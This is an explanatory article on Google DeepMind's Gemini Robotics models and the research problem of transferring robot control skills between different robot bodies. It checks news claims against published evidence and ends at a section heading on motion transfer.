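# Google DeepMind's plan for one AI model that can control any robot

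## What the August 2026 report said, and the terms needed to follow it

Gemini Robotics is a family of AI models for controlling robots. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, builds it on Gemini, the company's general model for text, images, sound and video. Most robots in use today repeat a narrow sequence of programmed movements or are steered remotely by a person. A skill developed on one robot seldom carries over to another. Google DeepMind wants one model that can control any robot, using the robot's cameras and instructions in ordinary language. Will Knight reported in WIRED magazine that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has compared this aim to Android, the operating system used on phones from many manufacturers.

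The plan reached a wider public in the first days of August 2026, when the American news site ZeroHedge ran an article about Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind had released on 30 July. ZeroHedge reported that the release consisted of three models and that a single saved version of one of them had controlled three different hardware set-ups. It also reported that the technology could adapt to a new robot body within hours and was meant to become an "intelligence layer" for all robots. ZeroHedge went further and wrote that the model "ran hardware it was never designed for".

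Google DeepMind's own publications support the four statements fairly well, with some qualifications. They very probably don't support the extra sentence. Understanding why requires about ten technical terms, which can all be explained using one household chore.

### One chore, and the words for its parts

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the release post by Google DeepMind's head of robotics (Parada, 2026), describes the chore. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, is told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and sets the can down in the bin. The instruction is shortened below to "put the watering can on the lower shelf".

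An *embodiment* is a particular robot body, including its joints, hands, sensors and size. Fitting Apollo 2 with a different make of hand makes it a different embodiment, because the same command to close the hand has to produce different movements. A Franka Duo, a pair of robot arms without legs, is a third embodiment. It could do the chore only if someone put the table and shelf within its reach.

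A *degree of freedom* is one independent way a robot can move, usually one joint. The *end effector* is the part at the end of the arm that touches the can. Apollo 2 can use the SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, so two hands have 44, not counting the arms, torso or legs. The Franka Duo has two parallel grippers, each with one degree of freedom because its two fingers slide together and apart. To grip the watering can by its handle, a model therefore has to set 44 values for Apollo 2's hands and two for the Franka Duo's grippers.

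Something has to choose those numbers many times over while the robot moves. That is the *policy*, the function that turns what a robot senses and is told into its next movements. In symbols:

(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) = π(images, joint readings, instruction)

Here π is the policy, and each a is a set of movement commands for one instant. In the simplest arrangement, each set has one number per degree of freedom. The k sets form an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future movements that the model outputs at once. When the chunk runs out, the policy takes in new images and joint readings and produces another. If the can has slipped in the meantime, the next chunk can correct for it.

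A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy of this kind that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is the model card, or short technical description, for the smallest VLA in the July release. It lists the model's inputs as text, images and the robot's readings of its own joints, and its output as robot actions expressed as numerical values.

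An *embodied reasoning model*, or ER model, interprets the scene, plans the steps and checks progress, but leaves the movements to other software. The ER model in the July release accepts text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's model card (2026), so it cannot move a robot's joints by itself. For the watering can, it might produce four steps (go to the table, pick up the can, go to the shelves, put the can in the bin), pass each in turn to the VLA, and check the video after each one to judge whether it worked. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that many humanoid robots use this two-model arrangement. Because the two models are separate, the ER model may plan well for a robot that the VLA cannot move at all.

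The remaining terms concern training. A *demonstration* is a recording of a robot doing a task, usually with a person steering it. It includes the camera images, the joint readings and the person's commands. From many demonstrations, the VLA learns which movements tend to follow which images and instructions. It stores what it learns in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A *checkpoint* is one saved set of these parameters. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as a hundred recordings of a newly bought robot handling watering cans. This changes the parameters, which produces a new checkpoint.

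It matters that one checkpoint ran several robots, because this means they all used the same parameters. A laboratory could instead fine-tune a separate copy of a general model for each robot and still describe the result as one model on many bodies. The first Gemini Robotics was partly like that. Google DeepMind trained it mainly on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot that works at a table, and specialised it for Apptronik's earlier Apollo humanoid (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*). The accompanying technical report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), also describes general training followed by a stage of adaptation and specialisation.

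### How the four statements compare with Google DeepMind's account

ZeroHedge was right about the number of models. Parada's release post presents three: Gemini Robotics 2, the main VLA; Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner; and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer and so needs no network connection.

Other coverage also supports the claim that a single checkpoint was used. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* says, citing the post, that one checkpoint of the main VLA controlled three set-ups: Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands, Apollo 2 with hands made by Inspire, and a Franka Duo with a Robotiq gripper. The site gmagazine lists the same set-ups beside the results. All the results are Google DeepMind's own, and with the five-fingered hands the model failed more often than it succeeded on most of the listed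 tasks. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, had already controlled ALOHA 2, a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid without further training for each. Version 2 extended this to a humanoid's whole body, where the earlier models had moved only the upper half.

Parada's claim of adaptation within hours applies to On-Device 2, not to the VLA that controlled Apollo 2 as it walked across the room, and only to robots with two arms. The examples are three platforms called Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen. According to the model card, On-Device 2 has limited ability to control robots with many degrees of freedom, and its evaluation did not cover whole-body control or mobile platforms. Nothing in the release shows that a new humanoid could be walking within hours.

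It is also not quite clear what the few hours refer to. Parada writes of a few hours of data in one place, and of a few hours of adaptation time with typically fewer than 200 examples in another. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, refers to a few hours of training. Recording demonstrations requires a robot and an operator, while training requires computers, so a firm budgeting for a new robot would need to know the hours for each.

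Google DeepMind describes the scope of its "intelligence layer" differently in different places. In the release post, the layer is for "the next generation of truly adaptable robots". Parada told the press that a layer every robot could use was "our goal", according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The marketing makes broader claims. The family's product page from the summer, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, describes a layer "to power any kind of robot", and the current one, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises control of "any type of robot", from tabletop machines to full humanoids. Parada's wording is the most reliable, because a layer for every robot is still an ambition and the published tests cover a handful of robot bodies.

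### Did it run hardware it was never designed for?

The sentence could mean only that Franka did not design its arms with Gemini in mind, which is true but uninteresting. Most readers will take it to mean that the model controlled robots that were not in its training data, which would be a remarkable result. To judge the claim, readers need to know whether that data included Apollo 2, with its two kinds of hand, and the Franka Duo.

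Parada's post doesn't list the robots in that data, but nearly all the indirect evidence suggests that they included the ones the main VLA ran on. Its predecessor, Gemini Robotics 1.5, had already learned from recordings of ALOHA 2, a two-armed Franka robot and Apollo. Parada thanks Apptronik, among other partners, for its support. The post describes the main VLA as a model for full humanoids and other two-armed robots, which matches the hardware it ran on. Parada applies the phrase "completely new robot embodiments" to the bodies that On-Device 2 adapted to, rather than to the main VLA's robots, and gives the number of examples used. If a VLA had tied a knot with a 22-jointed hand that was absent from its training data, Google DeepMind would have made that the headline of the release.

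The older training data cannot by itself explain how Apollo 2 walks or uses its new hands, because Apollo 2 is a newer machine than the 2025 Apollo and the earlier models controlled only the humanoid's upper body. Google DeepMind probably collected new data for the new hardware, as it had for each earlier robot, though one particular combination of body and hand may have had few recordings or none. Nothing in the release supports ZeroHedge's sentence, and it is most likely wrong.

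### Three claims that sound alike

The mistake is common because "one model for many robots" can describe three different achievements. Suppose a company buys a robot and wants it to put the watering can on the lower shelf. If the model has already been trained on that kind of robot, the company can load the checkpoint and try it. If the model hasn't but can adapt, someone must first record demonstrations on the new robot and use them to fine-tune the model. The company avoids both that delay and dependence on Google DeepMind's choice of training robots only if the model can control an unfamiliar kind of robot without fine-tuning.

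| Claim | Robot in the original training? | Further training on that robot? | Evidence in the July 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model controls several trained bodies | Yes | No | One checkpoint on Apollo 2 with two kinds of hand and on a Franka Duo, assuming all were in the training data |
| The model adapts to a new body | No | Yes, typically with fewer than 200 examples | On-Device 2 on Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen |
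| The model controls an unseen body | No | No | None |

The term *zero-shot* adds to the confusion because it means "without training examples of the case being tested", and the case can be a task, a robot or a pairing of the two. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that version 1.5 could perform tasks on Apollo and the Franka arms that only ALOHA 2 had performed in the training data. This is *cross-embodiment transfer*, in which a model learns a skill from one robot body's data and uses it on another. The pairing of task and robot was new, but the model had trained on all of the robots. Google DeepMind also advertises on the Gemini Robotics 2 page that the model can complete tasks it has not trained on. Here, the new element is the task. Neither claim shows how the model would perform on a robot body it has never controlled.

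### The models so far

Developers can now try ER 2, the planner, as a preview, but only partners and testers selected by Google can use the VLAs, the models that move joints. The Next Web reported in July that this group numbered more than 100.

- 12 March 2025: Gemini Robotics, the first VLA of the family, which turned Gemini 2.0's grasp of images and language into robot movements. Later versions have superseded it.
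- 24 June 2025: Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA small enough to run on the robot itself. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* the advice is to pair it with separate controllers, specific to the hardware, that prevent collisions and limit force. On-Device 2 has taken its place.
- 25 September 2025: Gemini Robotics 1.5, which introduced motion transfer, Google DeepMind's training method for sharing movements between bodies, and which writes out intermediate reasoning before it moves. Version 2 followed it.
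- 14 April 2026: Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, an update of the planner alone. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, give reading the needle of a pressure gauge as an example of the reasoning it is for. ER 2 has since replaced it.
- 30 July 2026: Gemini Robotics 2, with control of a whole humanoid and of five-fingered hands, together with ER 2 and On-Device 2. The planner is open to developers, as Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* sets out. On-Device 2 is for trusted testers, and the main VLA went to early-access partners.
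- 10 November 2026: Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new main VLA that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as the most capable so far, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. It is available to Google's robotics partners, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026)).

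## Why skills learned on one robot fail on another, and the remedies

A policy learns to output commands for particular hardware. On a different robot, the same commands produce a different movement, and the camera images the policy uses to choose them look different too. Engineers can correct part of the mismatch with basic trigonometry. The rest is much harder to correct, especially differences in what happens when the robot touches something, and no published remedy removes it completely.

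### What changes with the body

Researchers usually write a policy as a probability distribution:

π(a | o, l)

This is the probability of the movements a, given the observation o (camera images and joint readings) and the instruction l. It is a distribution because more than one movement may work. For example, Apollo 2 could grasp the watering can by the handle or around the middle. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which the policy also depends on what the robot has recently seen and done, and on a context that can include a description of its body. Training on demonstrations maximizes the average of log π(a* | o, l), where a* is what the human operator did in that situation.

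The short version does not include the robot's body. This does no harm with one robot, because its body never changes, but with two robots the same observation and instruction can require different movements. Unless the observation o shows which robot is acting, the policy can only learn a compromise between those movements or a guess.

The most obvious difference is in the length of a, which contains far more numbers for Apollo 2's hands than for the Franka Duo's grippers. Even when a is the same length for two robots, its third number may drive an elbow on one and a wrist on the other, and it may stand for a position, a change of position or a speed.

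What the camera sees also changes from robot to robot. A wrist camera sees mostly the robot's own gripper, and a camera on a tall humanoid's head sees the table from higher up than one on a tripod. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that sensor placement and body shape determine what a robot can observe. For example, an arm reaching for the can may hide it from the camera.

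Robots also differ in timing, which is easy to overlook. An action chunk of 30 movements lasts one second on a robot that carries out 30 movements a second, but three seconds on one that carries out 10. A chunk that tilts the watering can quickly on the first robot therefore tilts it slowly on the second.

### A worked example with two joints

Take an arm that moves in a flat plane, with its shoulder at the origin. The upper link has length L₁ and the lower link has length L₂. The shoulder raises the upper link by an angle θ₁ above the horizontal, and the elbow turns the lower link by a further angle θ₂. The hand is then at

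x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Roboticists call this calculation *forward kinematics*. Suppose both links are 0.3 m long and a policy has learned to grasp the can's handle at joint angles of 30° and 60°. The hand is then at x = 0.3 cos 30° + 0.3 cos 90° ≈ 0.26 m and y = 0.3 sin 30° + 0.3 sin 90° = 0.45 m.

If an arm with a 0.4 m upper link receives the same two angles, its hand goes to (0.35, 0.50) m, 10 cm from the handle, and the gripper misses it. The policy interpreted the scene and the instruction correctly, but the same angles produce a different hand position on this arm.

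Working backwards from the position of the hand to the joint angles, which is called *inverse kinematics*, repairs the error. The law of cosines gives the elbow:

cos θ₂ = (x² + y² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2 L₁ L₂) = (0.27 − 0.16 − 0.09) / 0.24 ≈ 0.083, so θ₂ ≈ 85.2°

The shoulder angle is the direction of the target minus the amount by which the bent elbow swings the hand round:

θ₁ = arctan(y / x) − arctan(L₂ sin θ₂ / (L₁ + L₂ cos θ₂)) ≈ 60.0° − 35.1° = 24.9°

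With its joints at 24.9° and 85.2°, the longer arm puts its hand in the same place as the shorter one did. Any robot with accurate measurements of its own links can calculate such angles thousands of times a second.

The repair is still incomplete because it changes the tilt of the hand. The lower link of the first arm pointed straight up (30° + 60° = 90°), while that of the second leans 20° past the vertical (24.9° + 85.2° ≈ 110°), so a can held rigidly in the hand would tilt by the same 20°. Two joints cannot set both the position and the tilt, and the arm would need a third joint at the wrist to turn the hand back. The arm can also reach the same point with the elbow bent the other way (95.1° and −85.2°), and on a crowded shelf only one of the two solutions may be free of obstacles. Some targets have no solution. The shorter arm reaches 0.6 m and the longer one 0.7 m, so the shorter arm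 cannot perform a skill recorded at 0.65 m on the longer one.

### What the trigonometry leaves out

Inverse kinematics deals with where the hand is, but not how it holds things. Two sliding fingers pinch a handle from either side, while five jointed fingers can wrap around it, and changing the arm's angles can't convert one grip into the other.

The same command can also produce different forces on different robots. Once the can is touching the shelf, a command to move 2 mm further down only makes the arm press harder. The added force depends on how stiffly the motors hold their position. An arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre adds 2 newtons, about the weight of an apple, and one with 10,000 adds 20, which may be enough to buckle thin plastic. The torque needed to hold the can also depends on the arm's length. Holding a 1 kg can at full stretch takes about 5.9 newton-metres at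 the shoulder of the 0.6 m arm and 6.9 at that of the 0.7 m arm, not counting the weight of the arms themselves. A humanoid also has to lean back a little as it holds the can out, or it will topple. An arm fixed to a table doesn't need to balance, so its recordings contain no examples of balancing.

Finally, the policy's camera images still show an unfamiliar gripper. The policy selects movements based on those images, and the correction acts only afterward.

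### Pooling recordings from many robots

One remedy is to train a model on so many types of robot that it learns which differences between them matter. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), the first large public attempt, is now mainly of historical interest, but later work still builds on its data. It pooled 60 existing datasets into a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. The team trained its models on only nine of those types because the collection kept growing after the experiments.

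The team first needed a common output format for all nine robots. They chose seven numbers: three for the position of the end effector (the robot's hand), three for its orientation and one for the gripper's opening. This avoids the worst of the two-joint problem, since the numbers describe the hand and not the joints. But the team left each robot's coordinate axes as they were, and the numbers could stand for positions or speeds, depending on how each laboratory had controlled its robot. As the team acknowledges, the same seven numbers can therefore produce very different motions on different robots.

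The researchers then retrained two of Google's earlier robot models on the pooled data. RT-1, a small network of 35 million parameters, became RT-1-X. RT-2, which has 55 billion parameters and had already learned from images and text on the web, became RT-2-X. Across 3,600 trials on six robots, the results depended heavily on how much data each robot had of its own. In four of the five settings with little data, RT-1-X beat the method that the dataset's creators had developed for it, and its average success rate across the five was 1.5 times that of those methods.

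Pooling data from different robots lowered success rates on robots that already had plenty of data. On Google's own robot, RT-1-X succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 92% for the original RT-1, which was trained on that robot alone. Two laboratories tested RT-1-X on a small arm called WidowX. It scored 27% in both, while an RT-1 trained only for that arm scored 40% in one and 30% in the other. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to the network's size, since a small network has to spread its capacity over nine robots. RT-2-X's results partly support this explanation. It scored 91% on Google's robot and 50% and 30% in the two WidowX laboratories, so it clearly beat RT-1 once and roughly matched it twice. But RT-2-X is more than a thousand times larger than RT-1 and was also trained on web data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

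A better-controlled test compared RT-2 with RT-2-X on Google's robot. On unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, the two models scored about the same, at 62% and 61%. On skills that appeared only in the WidowX robot's recordings, RT-2 scored 27% and RT-2-X scored 76%. When the team removed the main WidowX dataset from the training mixture, RT-2-X's score fell to 43%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from that dataset, which is good evidence of cross-embodiment transfer. However, the experiments did not test the model on a robot absent from its training data.

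Pooling also brings in other people's errors, and more data with such errors may well make a policy worse. Alibaba's Qwen team cleaned public datasets for its own AI model and reported the problems it found in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). Different datasets used different conventions for the joint angles of the same model of robot. In one group of recordings, from the UR family of industrial arms, 81% of the episodes failed a check that the robot's motion followed its commands.

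### Describing movements by what the camera sees

Qwen-RobotManip, the VLA that came out of this effort, goes a step beyond the seven numbers. It describes each movement of the end effector in the camera's coordinates. "Two centimetres to the right in the image" means the same thing for every robot that the camera is watching, whichever way the robot's base faces. Let R be the rotation from the end effector's axes to the camera's, Δp the planned shift of the end effector and ΔR its planned turn. The model learns to output

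(R Δp, R ΔR Rᵀ)

which is the same shift and the same turn as the camera would measure them. Movements that look alike then have similar numbers. Software on the robot converts them back into joint commands, much as in the two-joint example.

The team represents every robot with the same list of 80 numbers, which has fixed places for the joints, end effector, gripper and fingers of each arm. A one-armed robot leaves most places empty, and training ignores the empty ones. The model also receives a short record of what the robot has just seen and done, which it can use to infer how that robot's body responds.

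To test transfer, the team fine-tuned the model in simulation on a two-armed AgileX robot, then ran it on three other makes of arm. It succeeded in 23.9% of attempts on average when it output camera-based movements, and in 14.5% when it output joint angles. π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence that predates its π0.7, scored 7.5% with end-effector movements and 9.2% with joint angles.

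Success varied widely around the average. On the ARX arm, which resembles the AgileX in shape and reach, it was 42.9%, not much above the 37.6% for joint angles. The change of coordinates made the largest difference on the UR5, where success rose from 4.1% to 22.8%. On the Franka, which has seven joints and a longer reach, success rose only from 1.8% to 5.9%. The team made the test easier by keeping the cameras in the same place and starting every robot's end effector in a matching pose.

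The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* calls these robots unseen, but they were absent only from the fine-tuning data. The earlier training data included Franka, UR and ARX arms, both in real recordings and in synthetic ones made by replacing human hands in videos with drawings of robot arms. The experiment therefore shows the model trying to transfer a set of tasks to robots it had already trained on, and failing most of the time. It doesn't show that the model can control an unfamiliar robot.

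A smaller test on real hardware went better. The team fine-tuned one policy on 6,000 demonstrations from an AgileX robot and 130 from an ARX robot, then gave the ARX four tasks that nobody had demonstrated on it. The policy succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts (55%), compared with 5 of 40 for a version without the shared description of end-effector movements. The shared description clearly helped here, although ten attempts per task is a small sample.

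The method requires accurate measurements of each camera's position and lens properties, both during training and on every robot that uses the model. If a camera is knocked out of place, the end effector will go to the wrong spot.

### Separate parts for each robot

Other designs share only the middle of the network across robots. Octo and CrossFormer, both from 2024, have modules that translate each kind of robot's data to and from a form the shared network can process. Outputs of different lengths don't have to fit one format, which made it possible to train one model on very different machines. CrossFormer's training covers robots that drive, walk and fly, as well as arms.

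If no existing module fits a new robot, someone has to add one. The new module starts with arbitrary parameters, so its outputs are meaningless until it has learned from that robot's data. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) make this criticism of most cross-embodiment policies, which they regard as tied to the bodies in their training data. Separate modules suit a laboratory with a known set of robots, but they help much less with controlling any robot, because each unfamiliar design requires new demonstrations.

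### Giving the model a description of the joints

The body can also enter the policy directly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report*, describe a family of VLAs from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics that take two further inputs. In the notation used above, the policy becomes

π(a | o, l, U, C)

where U is a description of the robot's links and joints and C holds the position and lens properties of each camera. U comes from a URDF, a standard file that manufacturers and researchers already use to simulate a robot. The two-joint example shows why it should help: with L₁ and L₂ among its inputs, a model can in principle learn the whole family of corrections and not only the angles for one arm.

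URDF files define joint axes inconsistently. One file may have an elbow turn about its x-axis, while another uses the z-axis for the same kind of elbow. The team therefore rewrites each file so that every joint turns about, or slides along, its own z-axis, and checks that the parts of the robot stay where they were. The model treats the body as a graph, with joints as points and the number of steps between them as a measure of how closely they are connected. The same network can process the 31 points of a Unitree G1 humanoid and the 54 of a larger robot.

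The most informative test used two similar arms, Piper and Piper-X. They have the same sensors and report the same number of joint values, but their joints are arranged differently. A policy without a description of the body has little information about which arm it is controlling. The researchers tested policies on Piper-X with five tasks that operators had demonstrated only on Piper. HoloBrain-0.5 completed 63% of the steps on average and π0.5 completed 17%. The older π0 reached 28%, which suggests that averages over five tasks are rather noisy, but HoloBrain-0.5's lead is too large to be noise alone.

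It is less certain how much of HoloBrain-0.5's lead over π0.5 comes from U. The two models also differ in architecture and data, and HoloBrain-0.5 was trained partly on Horizon's own recordings of Piper and Piper-X. It had therefore already been trained on other tasks with Piper-X, and only the combination of task and robot was new.

Lin and colleagues also adapted HoloBrain-0.5 to the Unitree G1, a humanoid absent from their original training data. After further training on a limited set of G1 demonstrations, the model completed 70% of the steps in three tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations. It put a bag of clothes on a table every time, but completed only 28% of the steps in handing the bag to a person. A separate program, HoloMotion-1, tracked the motion of the whole body, so the result provides little evidence about whether a VLA can learn to keep an unfamiliar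 humanoid upright.

Like Qwen-RobotManip, the method relies on accurate measurement. Where public datasets lacked reliable camera positions, people had to mark matching points in the images by hand so that software could reconstruct the positions. A URDF, as the model uses it, describes geometry, such as the distance between two finger joints, but not how rubbery the fingertips are or how far the motors give way when the gripper touches a shelf.

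### Hiding the gripper from the model

Cloak, from Stanford University, addresses the change in appearance. It argues that inverse kinematics can handle the differences in geometry, and that the main obstacle is an unfamiliar gripper in the wrist camera's view. A model trained on one gripper has seen it in the same part of every image and has come to depend on seeing it there.

The method hides the gripper from the model. Software uses the robot's known shape and current joint readings to work out which parts of the image the gripper covers, and the model's vision network ignores those parts. During training, the software also varies the gripper's computed outline at random so that the model doesn't depend on one shape. On a new robot, the same software computes a new outline.

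A second step translates the movements. The model still outputs joint angles for the robot it learned on. Forward kinematics converts these into the positions of two fingertips, and inverse kinematics finds the joint angles that put two fingertips of the new robot in the same places. This extends the fix from the two-joint example to position and tilt.

Piseno and colleagues used this method to fine-tune π0.5 on about 75,000 recordings of a Franka arm with one type of gripper, then tested the model on four kinds of everyday task with four robot bodies. The table shows the average progress through each task over 48 trials per body. On the new bodies, the unmasked model also used the same fingertip translation, so masking is the only difference between the columns.

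| Body | Gripper visible | Gripper hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, original gripper | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Franka arm, different gripper | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| YAM arm with its own gripper | 69.5% | 86.3% |
| Franka arm, five-fingered Sharpa hand | 54.4% | 81.8% |

Hiding the gripper barely reduced performance on the original robot and recovered most of the loss on the others. Removing the wrist camera altogether cut progress on the original robot to 36.5%, because the model needs the rest of that camera's view. Without random variation of the outline, progress with the five-fingered hand dropped to 65.1%.

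Of the results here, these come closest to controlling a robot for which the model has no training data, but they hold only for a narrow kind of task. The software treated the five-fingered hand as a gripper with two tips, the thumb and the middle finger, and a single number from the model moved the whole hand between a fixed open shape and a fixed closed one. The researchers also designed a camera mount that put the fingers at about the same place in the image as the old gripper. They do not claim dexterous skill. This method could probably pick up a watering can by its handle but not unscrew a bottle cap using only the hand that holds the bottle.

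Cloak's results point to appearance as the main obstacle, and Qwen-RobotManip's point to the description of movement. These results are consistent if, for simple grasping, geometry is the first obstacle and appearance the second. Qwen-RobotManip hardly worked at all on the UR5 and the Franka when it used raw joint angles. In Cloak's Stanford experiments, where the geometry had been corrected, the unmasked model still made 54% to 70% progress on new bodies, and hiding the gripper from view recovered most of the loss. Neither experiment tested tasks in which force decides the outcome.

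### The argument that a gap remains

Each of these methods still required people to do some work on the new robot, whether calibrating a camera, standardising a URDF or matching fingertips. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in August by researchers at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, examines this remaining work. It defines the embodiment gap as the distance between what robots can share (models, representations or data) and what is needed to use it on a particular robot.

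The authors first observe that a shared model never moves a robot by itself. Someone has to connect its plans to skills the robot has, match its outputs to the robot's controls, get contact and force right, and make sure the robot can stop safely and recover after a failure. A success rate measured after this work is finished doesn't show how much of it people had to do. Two models may both succeed 80% of the time, but a buyer would value them very differently if one needed an afternoon of adjustment and the other three months. The authors conclude that larger models and datasets have let robots share more, but that a substantial part of the work on each robot remains.

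To support this, three researchers independently sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by what they share and where the main remaining work lies. Methods that share plans tend to leave the work of connecting those plans to skills unfinished, while methods that share something closer to movement tend to leave problems of control and contact unsolved. The researchers placed none of the 21 in the category for safety and recovery, which the paper interprets as a sign that the field has not yet made safe stopping and recovery a central research aim.

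The sorting is weaker evidence than it looks. The three researchers agreed on what was shared in 16 of the 21 cases, but on where the work remained in only 10, and the argument depends on the second judgement. The rules may also partly explain why the last category is empty. Each method goes in only one category, and if both control and contact remain unsolved, it goes under whichever has to come first. A method that solves none of the later stages would therefore go in an earlier category.

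A second count, by Domae and colleagues, is more convincing. They searched the published material on nine groups of well-known systems, including Octo and the Open X-Embodiment models, for details of the work done on the target robot. They found no figures for safety stops, human interventions or recoveries for seven of the groups, and too little detail about set-up or calibration for three. Readers of those papers can't tell how much of a good result came from the model and how much from researchers helping the robot.

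Their remedy is a report card of eleven items, including the data collected on the target robot, the parts of the model that changed, the calibration, the resets and the causes of failure. They also propose a curve showing how performance rises with the amount of adaptation. HoloBrain-0.5's 70% on the Unitree G1 is a single point on such a curve, so we can't tell from it whether half as many demonstrations would have worked nearly as well. Google DeepMind's figure of fewer than 200 examples for On-Device 2 covers one of the eleven items.

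Scale might solve some of these problems, since a model with enough experience of calibration errors, slips and recoveries could learn to handle them itself. In the Open X-Embodiment tests, RT-2-X performed the WidowX skills on Google's robot 76% of the time with 55 billion parameters and 44% with 5 billion, even though the smaller version was also given a short history of images. Domae and colleagues expect that records of failed attempts and repairs could become training data, but such records are hard to get. The internet already held vast quantities of text and images, but not the forces in a robot's fingers, and a touch sensor on one hand doesn't give the same readings as a different sensor on another. The survey contains no new experiments and doesn't compare the gap across model or dataset sizes, so it cannot show whether the gap is closing. It does make a good case that the gap exists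 today and that published success rates are a poor guide to its size.

The survey sorts current research into three overlapping directions. One shares knowledge of scenes and tasks, another shares robot data and interfaces, and the third learns how the behaviour of one body corresponds to that of another. According to the survey, the third deals with bodily differences most directly, but nobody has yet established what data it needs to grow. Google DeepMind's motion transfer appears to belong to this third direction.

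## How Gemini Robotics shares motions between robots

One model can control several robots without applying skills learned on one to the others. The camera images show which robot is acting, so the model could in effect learn a separate policy for each robot, with one set of movements for scenes containing ALOHA 2's grippers and another for scenes containing Apollo's hands. Google DeepMind developed motion transfer, introduced in version 1.5, to make the model reuse skills across robots. The company's experiments suggest that the model does this between robots it has trained on, but the company has published very little about how the method works.

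### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells ALOHA 2 to hang a roll of tape on a wall hook. With the first version of the model, from March 2025, the robot sends its camera images and joint readings to a remote data centre, along with the instruction rephrased as a question about what action the robot should take to hang the tape. According to *Gemini Robotics*, the technical report on that version, the work is split between the data centre and the robot because large models are slow and need hardware that a robot often cannot carry.

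The backbone, which runs in the data centre, is a smaller network trained to imitate the first ER model, a technique called distillation. Google DeepMind cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The decoder, a second network on the robot's computer, then produces the action chunk. Getting from camera image to finished chunk takes about 250 milliseconds.

The robot carries out 50 movements a second, so it makes 12 or 13 while it waits for the next chunk. Each chunk has to contain at least that many movements, or the arm will stop and start. Chunks of this length keep the motion smooth but don't remove the delay. If the tape slips, the earliest correction arrives a quarter of a second later, and by then an arm moving at half a metre a second has travelled about 12 cm.

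These figures are for the first version. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on its successor, gives no delay or control rate for the newer VLA and doesn't explain how it divides the work between the data centre and the robot. According to the report, the model outputs continuous numbers for the robot's actions, and also text when it reasons before moving. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, lists an input limit of 32,000 tokens, which are small pieces of text or image.

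### From specialised copies to one checkpoint

For the first version, Google DeepMind spent 12 months recording thousands of hours of demonstrations on a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots. It trained the model on these demonstrations and on web pages, computer code, images and video. The model could do many short tasks on ALOHA 2 without further training, but the team fine-tuned a separate copy for anything harder.

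The team trained a separate copy of the model for each of six long and delicate tasks, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box, using between 2,000 and 5,000 further demonstrations per task. These copies succeeded 79% of the time on average. When the team trained the same kind of model on only those demonstrations, without the general robot training, it never succeeded at any of the six tasks.

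The team used the same approach to adapt the ALOHA-trained model to new robots, fine-tuning it on a pair of Franka arms and on the Apollo humanoid. On the Franka arms, it succeeded 63% of the time on average. For comparison, the team trained a diffusion policy from scratch for each task. A diffusion policy starts with random movements and refines them over several steps. In familiar conditions, the fine-tuned Gemini model matched the diffusion policies or did slightly better. Its lead on the Franka arms was larger when conditions changed. With new lighting, backgrounds or clutter, it got 50% of the way through its tasks on average, compared with 22% for the diffusion policies. With new objects or positions, the figures were 44% and 21%.

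The team suggests that the model carried its robustness over from one robot to another, but much of the difference in how the models coped with clutter and poor light could come from Gemini's training on text and images, which the diffusion policies lacked. Abdolmaleki and colleagues later wrote, however, that the specialised Franka and Apollo models generalised little beyond variations of the tasks they had trained on.

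Version 1.5 replaced the specialised copies with one checkpoint that controlled all three robots, trained on recordings of thousands of tasks. The first On-Device model, released three months earlier, had needed a different checkpoint for each robot. In one exception, described in a footnote, the team trained the 1.5 model further on the Franka arms to raise the success rate on a set of long tasks that combined the VLA with the ER planner.

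### What Google DeepMind discloses about motion transfer

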